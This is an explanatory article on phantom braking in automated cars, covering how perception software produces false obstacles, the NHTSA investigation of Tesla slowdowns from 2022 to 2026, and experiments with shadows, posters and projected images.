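# Phantom braking: why automated cars brake for obstacles that are not there

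## How an automated car decides to brake

Phantom braking is automatic braking, or sharp automatic slowing, when nothing in the road warrants it. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the notice that opened an investigation of Tesla cars by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that consumers use this name for the experience. It happens both in cars with driver-assistance features and in driverless cars. In some cases, the road is empty and the software mistakes a shadow, a picture or a reflection for an object. In others, the car brakes for a real object, such as a plastic bag, that a human driver would drive over.

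A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Making the system less ready to brake reduces that risk but raises the chance that the car will hit a real person. How far engineers can avoid this tradeoff depends on where in the car's software the false obstacle arises and what could have removed it before the car braked.

### Three events with one name

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed set by the driver and slows the car for traffic ahead. According to Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, a sensor at the front monitors the distance and relative speed of the next vehicle, and the system applies limited braking if that vehicle slows quickly or another one cuts in. When cruise control slows the car for an obstacle that is not there, the car usually keeps rolling. The Tesla complaints were of this type. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which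 closed the investigation, drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and most overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly a third of the acceleration due to gravity.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that works whether or not the driver is using cruise control. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a system that detects an imminent crash, brakes if the driver has not, and adds force if the driver is braking too weakly. AEB brakes late and hard, and under a United Nations regulation quoted in *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021), the emergency phase begins when the system commands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². A chime and a warning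 light normally accompany the braking, so a driver can usually tell AEB from a cruise-control slowdown. This sign is not always reliable, because the US standard, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, does not require the warning in its tests behind a lead vehicle if adaptive cruise control is engaged.

Owners have alleged crashes from false AEB activations, whereas NHTSA identified no collisions in the Tesla slowdowns. Owners of Honda CR-V and Accord cars sent NHTSA 1,294 complaints of inadvertent emergency braking, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second inquiry, into the Honda Insight and Passport, in which owners alleged a crash in three of 475 reports. In both inquiries, Honda responded that some customers may not have understood the system's limits.

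In a driverless car, the software that steers and sets the speed also controls the brakes, and no driver is at the pedals to cancel a hard stop. The car may stop completely in a lane of moving traffic, or it may swerve. Taş and Stiller (2020) point out in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* that a false object close to the car on a multi-lane road will trigger either a hard stop or a swerve.

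### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, but not how far the light has travelled. An object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height h = f × H / Z, where f is the focal length of the lens. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres makes an image 34 pixels tall. A 0.85-metre-tall picture of a person on the back of a van 25 metres away makes an image of the same height.

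Software with only one camera has to infer distance from indirect cues. It can assume that a pedestrian is of typical height, or it can use the point where the feet meet the road and assume that the road is flat. It can also measure how fast the pedestrian's image grows from one frame to the next. A neural network learns cues like these from the many road scenes it is trained on. All of them can fail. A shadow, for example, has an outline and a position on the road, and a single image contains no measurement of height that would show the shadow is flat.

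Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives distance directly. The change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar is much worse at measuring direction, and many automotive units can barely measure height, so a metal plate on the road or a sign above it can look much like a stopped car. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023) describes a long-standing test for this, in which testers drive a car at a steel trench plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and about an inch thick, to find out whether it brakes for something it could safely roll over.

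Lidar works like radar but uses laser pulses instead of radio waves. It sends them in many narrow directions and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. A shadow on the road appears in this cloud as flat road. But lidar captures little of the colour and texture that help distinguish a bag from a rock, and a mirror can reflect a pulse so that points appear where there is no object.

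### One frame on its way to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and taking ten camera frames a second. The shadow of a bridge lies across the road 90 metres ahead.

The frame goes first to the detector, usually a neural network trained on images in which people have marked cars, pedestrians and other objects. The detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. The false obstacle first appears at this stage, when the detector draws a box around the shadow and labels it "car" with a score of 0.42. The score reflects how strongly the pattern resembles the cars in the training images. It can be read as a 42% chance that the box contains a car only if the developers have checked the detector's scores against real outcomes and adjusted them.

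The system then compares the detection's score with a threshold and treats the detection as real if the score is higher. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which tested detectors in the open-source driving software Autoware, used a threshold of 0.35, which the shadow would pass. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the shadow, but it would also remove any real car that scored 0.42 because spray half hid it.

Autoware can also bypass the threshold by grouping neighbouring lidar points into obstacles without identifying them. In the *MirrorGuard* recordings, false lidar points reached the later stages this way. Developers want this method because a car should stop for a fallen wardrobe even if no training image contained one.

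If the car has several sensors, sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate, and the rule for combining them strongly affects how often the car misses real obstacles or reports false ones. Suppose two sensors each detect 95 percent of real obstacles and report a false one in 1 percent of harmless scenes, with independent errors. If the system requires both to agree, false reports fall to 0.01 percent and detection falls to about 90 percent. If the system accepts a report from either sensor, detection rises to 99.75 percent and false reports nearly double. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since fog or glare can affect both sensors at once. Taş and Stiller observe that fusion produces false objects more often than it misses real ones, because designers want to avoid the severe consequences of a miss.

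The tracker then links detections in successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. This step is the best early chance to discard brief false detections. A persistence check can require, say, five frames in a row before the car acts, which filters out a shadow that looks like a car from only one angle. The check also delays braking for real obstacles by half a second, or 15 metres at this speed.

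Trackers also have to remember objects that briefly drop out of view. In the system that *The missing link* (2021) analyses, the tracker discards an object only after nine consecutive missed frames at ten frames a second. A car braking for a stopped vehicle would have to miss it for 14 frames in a row, nine to lose the track and five more without braking, before the interruption became hazardous. Discarding objects sooner is risky. In highway tests in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a lead car that vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds counted as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. But the tracker also retains false obstacles. Once the shadow has become a track, the car travels 27 metres during the nine missed frames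 needed to discard it.

Path prediction works out whether the object and the car will be in the same place at the same time. *MirrorGuard* counted a false track as a stop risk only if it overlapped the strip of road the vehicle would sweep, plus a margin of 0.3 metres. A false obstacle beside that strip would not make the car brake. A real object can also become a false hazard at this stage, when the software mistakes a car parked on the outside of a bend for one in the lane ahead.

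For objects in the path, a common measure of urgency is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. For the shadow, it is 90 / 30 = 3 seconds. Designers set a limit below which the system reacts, and *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) warns that a limit set too high makes AEB hypersensitive. A limit set too low can make it react too late. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), which studied alerts sent to drivers over a mobile network, found that a warning given three seconds or less before impact came too late for the driver to stop.

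The planner chooses what the car does. Taş and Stiller criticize conventional planners for braking the same way for a nearby object that may not exist as for one that certainly does, even though the doubt may be resolved within half a second. Their planner blends two plans, one that ignores the object and one that yields to it, and weights them by the probability that the object exists. It does this only while the car could still stop in time if the object turned out to be real. The car then slows slightly where a conventional planner would brake harshly. The paper sets out the mathematics but reports no driving trial, so how many false stops this would prevent on the road is still unknown.

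Once the planner orders the car to brake, no later step checks whether the obstacle is real. The brakes carry out the order, up to any limit on force set for the braking function. If the car has a driver, pressing the accelerator may cancel the order.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of a hazard where there is none. A missed detection, or false negative, is a failure to report a real hazard in time. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) gives counts of both for a last-resort brake designed to back up an automated car's main driving software. The counts come from simulated trials in which something crossed the vehicle's path and the system had to decide whether to brake.

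| | Braked | Did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| A collision that braking could avoid | 26,276 | 8,387 (missed detections) |
| No collision, even without braking | 799 (false positives) | 70,698 |

Recall, the share of real hazards for which the system braked, was 75.8 percent (26,276 of 34,663). Precision, the share of the times it braked that were justified by a hazard, was 97 percent (26,276 of 27,075). The false-positive rate, the share of harmless trials in which it braked, was about 1.1 percent (799 of 71,497).

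The system's precision of 97 percent depends on how common hazards are. The table has one avoidable collision for every two harmless trials. Suppose a real road had one for every 10,000 harmless crossings (an invented figure, and perhaps pessimistic about how dangerous roads are). With the same recall and false-positive rate, for each avoidable collision the system would brake correctly 0.76 times on average and needlessly about 112 times. Its precision would be under 1 percent.

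The false-positive rate needs a large number of harmless trials to be informative. In the paper's other set of trials, behind a braking lead car, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts. There were only 18 harmless trials, and the system braked in 4 of them.

### The trade-off curve

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the scores overlap. Some shadows score higher than some pedestrians in dark clothing, so any threshold between the two groups misclassifies a few of each. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold gives the trade-off curve, which engineers call the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from a threshold so high that the system reports nothing, and so makes no false positives, to one so low that it reports everything.

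A detector might find 95 percent of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.3, with false positives in 4 percent of harmless scenes. At 0.6, it might find 85 percent, with false positives in 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Raising the threshold moves the system along its curve, so it makes fewer false stops but misses more people. A better detector has a different curve, on which it might find 95 percent of pedestrians with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. This improvement requires new information or better use of existing information, such as another sensor, sharper images or more suitable training examples, because the detector has to separate the scores of shadows and pedestrians more clearly.

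Persistence checks and time-to-collision limits involve similar bargains, with lost time as part of the price.

Designers balance false positives against missed detections differently for different functions. *Vision Zero* (2019), which argues for gentler and earlier automatic braking, reports that makers tune AEB for an extremely low rate of false positives and accept more missed detections. The last-resort brake in the table has the same bias, with about 1 percent false positives and 24 percent misses, because its designers expect the main software to have dealt with most crossings already. For automated driving as a whole, *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020) reports that safe systems typically do the opposite, keeping missed detections low and accepting more false positives. The likely reason is that a driver can still act when AEB misses an obstacle, while a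 driverless car may have nobody to do so.

A change in the number of false stops after a software update is therefore hard to interpret on its own. False stops may fall because the detector improved, or only because engineers raised the threshold, which also makes the car miss more pedestrians. False stops can also rise when the detector improves. With the better detector described above, engineers could keep the old detection rate and cut false stops to an eighth, or they could lower the threshold until the car detected nearly every pedestrian but made more false stops than before.

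## Tesla's unexplained slowdowns on sunny highways, 2021 to 2026

From 2021, owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y reported that their cars slowed sharply on open highways with nothing ahead. NHTSA opened a defect investigation (PE22002) of the 2021 and 2022 model years on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. The investigation never went beyond a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, after which the agency can move to a fuller engineering analysis and eventually seek a recall.

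### Counting the complaints

When NHTSA opened its investigation, it had 354 complaints from the previous nine months and estimated that 416,000 cars were covered. It knew of no crash or injury. Owners wrote that the cars braked without warning and at random, often several times in one drive. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) counted 758 complaints. By the time the investigation closed, there were 1,182, and the number of cars covered had grown to 695,000, probably because Tesla was still building 2022 models when the investigation began.

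The closing document gives the number of complaints at the opening date as 314 instead of 354. Most of the difference comes from about 40 complaints that NHTSA listed in February 2022 but left out of its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which lists the 1,182 complaints behind the final total. NHTSA does not say why it dropped them. It may have merged duplicates or removed complaints about AEB, which it later treated separately.

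Tesla had 25,731 reports, far more than the 1,182 complaints made to NHTSA. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 in total, only 169 more than Tesla had alone, so roughly 1,000 of the complaints to the agency had apparently reached Tesla as well. The same table lists 3,547 distinct vehicle identification numbers. If these are the cars behind Tesla's reports, they averaged about seven reports each and made up about half a percent of the vehicle population. That would fit the owners' accounts of repeated braking, but NHTSA does not say what the number covers.

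These counts don't show how often the slowdowns happened per mile driven. In 2022 NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles the cars had covered with driver assistance switched on, which would have allowed it to calculate that rate, but it did not publish one. Complaint counts are a poor substitute because many owners never file a complaint, and a news story can prompt hundreds to file at once. NHTSA noted that complaints clustered around public events, including an earlier Tesla recall (21V-846), the opening of the investigation and the press coverage.

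### What the cars did

Many drivers described fast roads in sunshine with shadows on the road surface. The typical loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds corresponds to these average decelerations:

| Speed lost | Over 1 second | Over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 4.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 8.9 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

At 1.5 m/s² a passenger would notice the car slowing but might not be alarmed. Losing 20 mph in one second is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on dry road, so it was probably rare, if it happened at all. Both one-second figures exceed the 4 m/s² at which emergency braking begins under the United Nations regulation. Some of these cruise-control slowdowns may therefore have been as hard as an AEB activation without sounding its chime.

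One owner reported braking in this harder range. FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* quotes the complaint, first reported by Reuters, about a 2021 Model Y that slowed from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, a deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s². The owner's head snapped forward, and the owner reported almost losing control. Many others feared being hit from behind, according to CBS News' *NHTSA receives over 750 complaints of Tesla vehicles braking for no reason*. NHTSA later concluded that the cars had neither come to a complete stop nor steered out of their lanes, although CBS News had written that they "suddenly stopped".

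Some complaints involve real vehicles rather than shadows. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11450616*, a copy of a complaint on the closing list, the owner of a 2022 Model 3 describes an alert and rapid braking on two-lane highways, most often when a large van or truck was approaching in its own lane. The car's error was to treat these vehicles as threats. Oncoming traffic leaves little time to correct such an error. If both vehicles are doing 60 mph, they close at about 54 metres a second, so a truck 150 metres away is 2.8 seconds from the car. The gap would shrink by 27 metres during a half-second persistence check. The alert also suggests that collision warning or emergency braking was involved, so NHTSA had not removed every such complaint from its list.

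Another owner, in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11481352*, reported that the car slowed for trucks 12 to 15 seconds ahead (roughly 400 metres) in a 70 mph zone when both vehicles were cresting rises. Once it slowed so quickly that the tyres squealed. The owner suspected that the car was misjudging the distance across the dip. This could happen if software estimates distance from the point where a truck meets the road and assumes that the road is flat. Suppose a level camera is 1.4 metres above the road, and the truck is 400 metres away on a stretch of road 4 metres lower. The line of sight to the truck's wheels drops 5.4 metres over 400. On flat ground, a line that steep would reach the road after 104 metres, so the software would place the truck at about a quarter of its true distance. Tesla's neural networks may not use this rule, and no public document identifies the cause of the slowdowns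 this owner described.

A later complaint concerned braking at two particular intersections. The owner asked Tesla for a service visit, but Tesla ran a remote diagnosis instead and found no faults. According to VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11604996*, Tesla replied that the system "may occasionally cause vehicle to brake when not required". If the error lay in perception, a diagnosis would be expected to find no faults, because the software can misread a scene while the cameras and computer work as designed.

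### Removing the radar

In mid-2021, shortly before complaints began to increase, Tesla stopped using radar in these models and relied on eight cameras alone. Tesla had presented the change partly as a way to fix phantom braking.

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued against using radar in a June 2021 talk at a workshop of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reported on the talk. A viewer's notes, *Tesla Vision*, record two kinds of false alarm that he attributed to radar. A manhole cover could return a stronger echo than the car ahead and trigger automatic emergency braking. Bridges caused false slowdowns, which the notes describe as very common with Tesla's older software. A blog post about the talk from Cadence, a chip-design software company, adds that Karpathy thought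 the engineering effort spent on radar and sensor fusion would be better spent on vision.

Radar has trouble with bridges because it measures height poorly, as InsideEVs explains in its account of the talk. (InsideEVs refers to the shadow of an overpass, but a shadow returns no radar echo, so the overpass itself is the likelier cause.) Measuring speed doesn't help, because a bridge, a manhole cover and a stalled car all approach a moving car at that car's own speed, and the radar registers all three as stationary. If the software brakes for every stationary echo, it will brake for bridges, but if it ignores them, it may hit stalled cars. Engineers can compromise by having the software act on a stationary echo only when the camera also detects a vehicle in the same place. But then a momentary false detection by the camera near a bridge is enough to make the car slow down.

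Karpathy also showed the radar losing and regaining track of a hard-braking car ahead several times, which made the Tesla's own braking uneven. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked in a tweet that April, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He chose vision, which he said was much more precise. Tesla expected its camera system to improve with training, and Karpathy said the company had trained it on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. The computer scientist Kilian Weinberger told the magazine that cheap cameras would let Tesla put the technology in every car it sold and collect data from all of them, but he was comparing their price with that of lidar, which these cars did not have.

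There are good reasons to doubt that removing the radar was the right fix. Tesla chose the examples in the talk, and they compared new software with old as well as two sets of sensors. A few clips in which the old system did worse don't show how often per thousand miles either system slowed for no reason. They also don't show whether a radar that measured height better, or a better rule for combining the sensors, would have prevented the needless slowing at bridges. Cadence's author knew of no other company that had given up radar.

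Dropping the radar also removed a possible check on the camera. Because a shadow returns no radar echo, a rule requiring both sensors to agree would reject most shadows that the camera mistook for cars. Musk's question also assumes that the software must rely on one sensor for everything, but it could use the camera to identify an object and the radar to measure its distance. The benefit depends, however, on how Tesla's older software combined the two. If it braked on a strong radar echo alone, the radar would have added false alarms at bridges without preventing any caused by shadows.

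Both sides can therefore be right about the errors they describe, because removing the radar could have ended slowdowns at bridges and started others at shadows. The effect on the number of phantom stops depends on which kind was more common, and Tesla has not published figures that would show this.

NHTSA came closest to an answer when it closed its investigation and wrote that Tesla's own complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the move to cameras alone. This is evidence against Tesla's claim that the change would help. But NHTSA did not say what the behaviour was or how strong the alignment was, and it did not say that the change caused the slowdowns. Tesla replaced its perception software at the same time, so the new software could have caused the slowdowns even if the cars had kept their radar. Comparing cars from the 2021 model year would have helped, since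 Tesla built some with radar and some without. If NHTSA made that comparison, it has not published the result.

### Two updates and a long decline

Tesla released firmware updates 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and 2022.4.5.17 in March. In the document closing its investigation, NHTSA says that the updates targeted the parts of the programming that affect unexpected deceleration, but gives no further detail. It then reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reported that, according to NHTSA, the updates appeared to have had the intended effect. NHTSA does not draw that conclusion in its closing document.

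The complaint totals make it possible to estimate how the decline unfolded, if the yearly incidents are complaints to NHTSA, as their size suggests.

| Period | New complaints | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February to 4 May 2022 | 404 | about 160 |
| 4 May 2022 to the end of 2023 | at least 357 | at least 18 |
| 2024 | 45 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 19 | 1.6 |
| 1 January to 29 June 2026 | 3 | 0.5 |

At least 424 of the final 1,182 complaints arrived after May 2022. The number would be higher if NHTSA later dropped any of the 758 complaints it had counted by then, and it may have, as it did with some of the first 354.

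Complaints came in fastest in the weeks around and after the two updates. This does not show that the updates failed, because the investigation had just made the news and owners could have been reporting slowdowns from months before. Complaints then fell steeply, though some still arrived every year until 2026. Better software could explain this pattern, but so could fading publicity, or owners getting used to the slowdowns or no longer using cruise control. Tesla also kept updating the cars' software after March 2022, so even a real improvement may not have come from those two updates. The fall is large enough that fewer slowdowns probably explain some of it, but complaints cannot show how much.

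Complaints also can't show how the updates worked. Tesla might have improved the detector, or it might only have raised the threshold or lengthened the persistence check, which would cause more missed detections. It might also have made the car slow more gently when a detection was uncertain.

NHTSA's letter of May 2022 defined the alleged defect to include missed emergency braking as well as false alerts and unnecessary braking. It also requested the time-to-collision values at which the cars warned and braked, and the dates and reasons for every relevant software change. *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), which NHTSA sent Tesla that July, left missed braking out of the definition. The closing document gives no figures for missed detections before or after the updates. The public therefore cannot tell whether Tesla built a better detector or accepted more misses to get fewer false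 slowdowns.

NHTSA also seems to have considered a more direct test of the updates. An apparent draft letter dated 30 May 2024, which NHTSA (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act, still has a placeholder for the investigator's name. It asks Tesla to list each software version with its release date, purpose and expected effectiveness, and to chart the releases against the cumulative number of affected cars. The chart could have shown whether reports from new cars levelled off after a particular update. The July 2024 letter does not include this request, but it does ask for the software version in each car at the time of each incident, from which NHTSA could have built a similar comparison.

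### What the closing settled

On 2 July 2026, Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA had closed its investigation without any action by Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. The agency said the slowdowns did not move the cars sideways in their lanes or shorten the gap to the vehicle behind enough to lead to a collision. It also said that neither it nor Tesla had identified a crash or an injury, and that complaints had nearly stopped.

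The absence of reported crashes is the strongest part of this reasoning. NHTSA received a similar number of complaints in its inquiry into the Honda CR-V and Accord, and 31 of those alleged a crash. None of the more than 25,000 Tesla reports described a collision, so the typical slowdown must have been much less dangerous than a false emergency stop. However, the crash count depends on owners and Tesla connecting a crash with a slowdown. A driver hit from behind might not have realised that the car had braked for nothing, and the police might have recorded only that the other driver was following too closely.

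The low hazard also depended on an attentive driver. In the typical complaint, the driver noticed the slowdown and pressed the accelerator within a few seconds. NHTSA's conclusion therefore applies to supervised driver-assistance features, and is weak evidence of how dangerous the same error would be in a driverless car.

NHTSA wrote that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety-related defect, and it kept the right to act later. It accepted that owners and Tesla's reports both described cars slowing suddenly with no vehicle or obstacle ahead to justify it.

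### The 148 clips

The most useful evidence may be a set of recordings that the public has not seen. In 2022 NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every test, study and investigation it had carried out on the alleged defect. Following up on that question in a July 2024 letter, the agency referred to "Investigation #3" and to 148 clips from it "determined to be false positive slowdowns". The wording suggests that Tesla had reviewed recordings from its cars and decided that nothing had warranted the slowdown in these 148.

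For each clip, NHTSA wanted the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speed before and after. The range of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s² rests mostly on drivers' estimates, and these measurements would replace it with data from the cars. The clips might also show how many slowdowns happened at shadows, under bridges or beside oncoming trucks. But even 148 confirmed cases would not give a rate unless Tesla also disclosed how many clips it had reviewed and how it had selected them.

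NHTSA has published its questions about the clips, but neither the clips nor Tesla's measurements. Under federal rules, a company can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential as business information, but it must normally supply a redacted version for the public. In a separate investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, EA22-002, Tesla sent nine responses between September and December 2022 and requested confidentiality for all of them in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Responses to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2022) states that no public version of them exists. Tesla's explanation in PE22002 of why the cars slowed is also not public, although NHTSA had asked for the cause and failure mechanism of each condition that could produce unnecessary braking.

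### The lawsuit and newer cars

A lawsuit could make some of this material public. On 26 August 2022, Jose Alvarez Toledo filed a proposed class action against Tesla in federal court in California over the same 2021 and 2022 models. According to *Tesla Hit with Class Action Over Alleged Sudden Braking Defect*, the complaint alleges that Autopilot and AEB engage "randomly and unexpectedly" when there is no hazard. The suit relies on a federal warranty law and California's consumer-protection laws, so it depends partly on what buyers paid for and what Tesla told them. A buyer could have such a claim without having been in a crash. The suit also covers AEB, which NHTSA set aside when it closed its own case.

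The lawsuit and NHTSA's closing document contain little information about newer Teslas. In 2024 NHTSA asked for complaint and software data on 2023 and 2024 Model 3 and Model Y cars to compare them with the cars under investigation, but the closing document gives no results for them. The 45, 19 and three incidents of the last years concern the 2021 and 2022 models, and a fall in complaints about those ageing cars cannot show how often newer models brake for nothing.

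## Experiments on shadows, pictures and reflections

Many drivers who complained to NHTSA about their Teslas remembered shadows on the road, but their complaints cannot show what the cars' software detected. In an experiment, researchers know what was in front of the car and can record how the detector responded. They have tested detectors on photographs of ordinary streets and tried to cause detection errors in cars by using projected figures, road paintings and mirrors. The mirror tests showed that lidar, which measures distance directly, also produces phantom obstacles.

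### How a shadow gets a high score

A detector learns to recognize pedestrians from examples rather than from a definition. During training, a program adjusts millions of internal weights until the detector's scores are high inside the boxes that people have drawn around pedestrians and low elsewhere. Early layers of the network respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a pair of legs or a wheel under a bumper. Any pattern that usually accompanies pedestrians in the training images can raise the score, even one that can also appear in a flat image.

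An invented detector with only three features illustrates the arithmetic. It adds up the evidence for a pedestrian as

z = −4 + 3 × outline + 2 × edge contrast + 2 × texture

and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A typical pedestrian has a value of 1 on each feature, so z is 3 and the score is 0.95. A pedestrian-shaped shadow has the outline and the edges but no clothing texture, so z is 1 and the score is 0.73, well above a threshold of 0.5. The shadow loses no points for being flat, because none of the features measures flatness.

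A shadow can even score higher than a person. A shadow cast by low sun on pale concrete has a much sharper edge than a grey coat against a grey wall. If the shadow's edge contrast is 2.5, z rises to 4 and the score to 0.98. Perhaps no training image had edges this strong, but the score still rises with edge contrast. A high score on an unusual input is therefore poor evidence that the training data contained anything like it. Real networks combine far more features in more complicated ways, but they can also fail like this.

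Training can correct the error if the images contain enough shadows of this kind without boxes around them. A common training penalty for giving background a score s is −ln(1 − s). The penalty is 1.3 for the shadow that scored 0.73 but only 0.02 for a patch of road that scores 0.02, so the shadow would change the weights much more. But most of the background in a street photograph is sky, wall and empty road, which the detector soon learns to score near zero. *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* (2018) describes a detector that gave ordinary roadside objects high scores as pedestrians. Its developers had to collect a separate set of pedestrian-free images to get enough of these lookalikes. Training on them reduced false positives but also somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

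Labelling rules can also keep a detector from learning that a poster is not a person. CityPersons, a set of labelled street images, marks people on posters and reflections in windows as "ignore", according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) describes a training method that takes no background examples from "ignore" regions. Training a detector on CityPersons in this way would never penalize it for detecting a poster as a person. If the test also ignored those regions, the published error rate would not include the mistake.

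Detectors learn some of these errors directly from wrong labels in their training data. The survey shows a dataset that labels reflections on car bodies and figures on posters as groups of distant people. In KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found 85 original boxes that marked a pedestrian where there was none.

A single image also leaves distance ambiguous, so a small picture of a person on a van can look the same as a larger person farther away. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people do well with single images. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) asked people to mark pedestrians in video frames shown in random order, so that they could not use motion. When set to find about 95 percent of pedestrians, the best detectors of the time made ten times as many errors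 as the people did. The single frames therefore contained much of the information needed to reject a false pedestrian. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

### False pedestrians in ordinary streets

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of a leading detector by cause. They ran it on 4,024 frames filmed from a car in Los Angeles, at a threshold that gave one false positive for every ten images, and inspected all 402 false positives. Most were pieces of background, mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. The rest were duplicate or badly placed boxes around real people, or errors in the dataset's own labels. The researchers suggested giving detectors a view of larger structures and a rough estimate of height, so that a traffic light high on its pole would look less like a person.

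Background errors, in which the detector reports a pedestrian where there is none, matter most for phantom braking. A duplicate box around a real pedestrian also counts as a false positive in the test, but a car that brakes for it is braking for someone who is there. Researchers have disagreed about how much each kind of error affects detector performance. *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (2015) removed every false positive that touched a labelled person and found that the miss rate fell by only about two percentage points, which left background errors as the main problem. Zhang and colleagues measured performance over a wider range of thresholds and found the two kinds about equally important.

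EuroCity Persons, which covers many European cities in all four seasons, gives a better idea of what a newer neural network gets wrong. At a permissive threshold, the network produced six false positives per image, about 60 percent of which were misplaced or duplicate boxes. At a strict threshold, it produced one false positive per 250 images, and the share of misplaced or duplicate boxes fell to about 40 percent. Most of the false positives that remained were background, posters or reflections, with no real person nearby. At an intermediate threshold, clothes, pictures of people and reflections were among the main causes of confusion.

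At that intermediate setting, the detector made 0.3 false positives per image. A car processing ten images a second would get three false positives a second, and even the strict threshold would produce one about every 25 seconds. Cars brake far less often than this, probably because most false pedestrians are on shopfronts and pavements outside the car's path, or disappear before they pass a persistence check.

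The same confusion affects other objects. *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery* (2026) shows a detector counting a tree's reflection in a building's window as a second tree. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for finding patterns in a vision model's errors, attributes some false car detections to background objects of similar colour and shape. That is an interpretation of example images, so it is weaker evidence than a count of such errors.

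Shadows are not among the main causes of false detections identified in these pedestrian studies, but they could still have contributed to the Tesla slowdowns. The studies were about false pedestrians in city streets, whereas the complaints mostly concerned highways, where a detector might label a shadow as a vehicle. Published measurements of how often shadows cause false obstacles in driving are hard to find. The evidence that shadows played a part in the Tesla complaints is mainly drivers' recollections and knowledge of how detectors work.

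Software that identifies shadows might help a car ignore them, but it also mistakes dark surfaces for shadows. A car that ignored everything marked as shadow could therefore miss a pedestrian in a black coat. *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* (2026) tested several methods on the darkest fifth of the pixels in each image, where this error is most likely. The paper's own method made the fewest false shadow detections, but the test did not involve driving.

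### Deceiving real cars

In 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues reported in *Phantom of the ADAS* that a projected image could make a Tesla brake. On a closed road, they projected the figure of a pedestrian onto the ground and drove a Model X towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its display and slowed to 14 mph.

This Model X had a forward radar, and a figure made of light returns no radar echo. Judging from the car's behaviour, the researchers believe that Tesla had adopted a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acted on the camera's detection even though the radar and ultrasonic sensors found nothing. Radar did not prevent the car from braking for a false pedestrian in this test, so Tesla's later decision to drop radar would not have reduced protection against this particular error.

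The researchers also added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard. A sign shown for 125 milliseconds, about three frames of ordinary film, made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car in the middle of the road. In a separate detection test with a projector, the Tesla recognised every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds. The Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers but does not brake, also issued false notifications.

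*bAdvertisement* (2022) found that the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored an object's colour and surroundings, and that a road sign hidden in a printed advertisement could fool it. A driver would see that the sign was part of an advertisement on the back of a bus.

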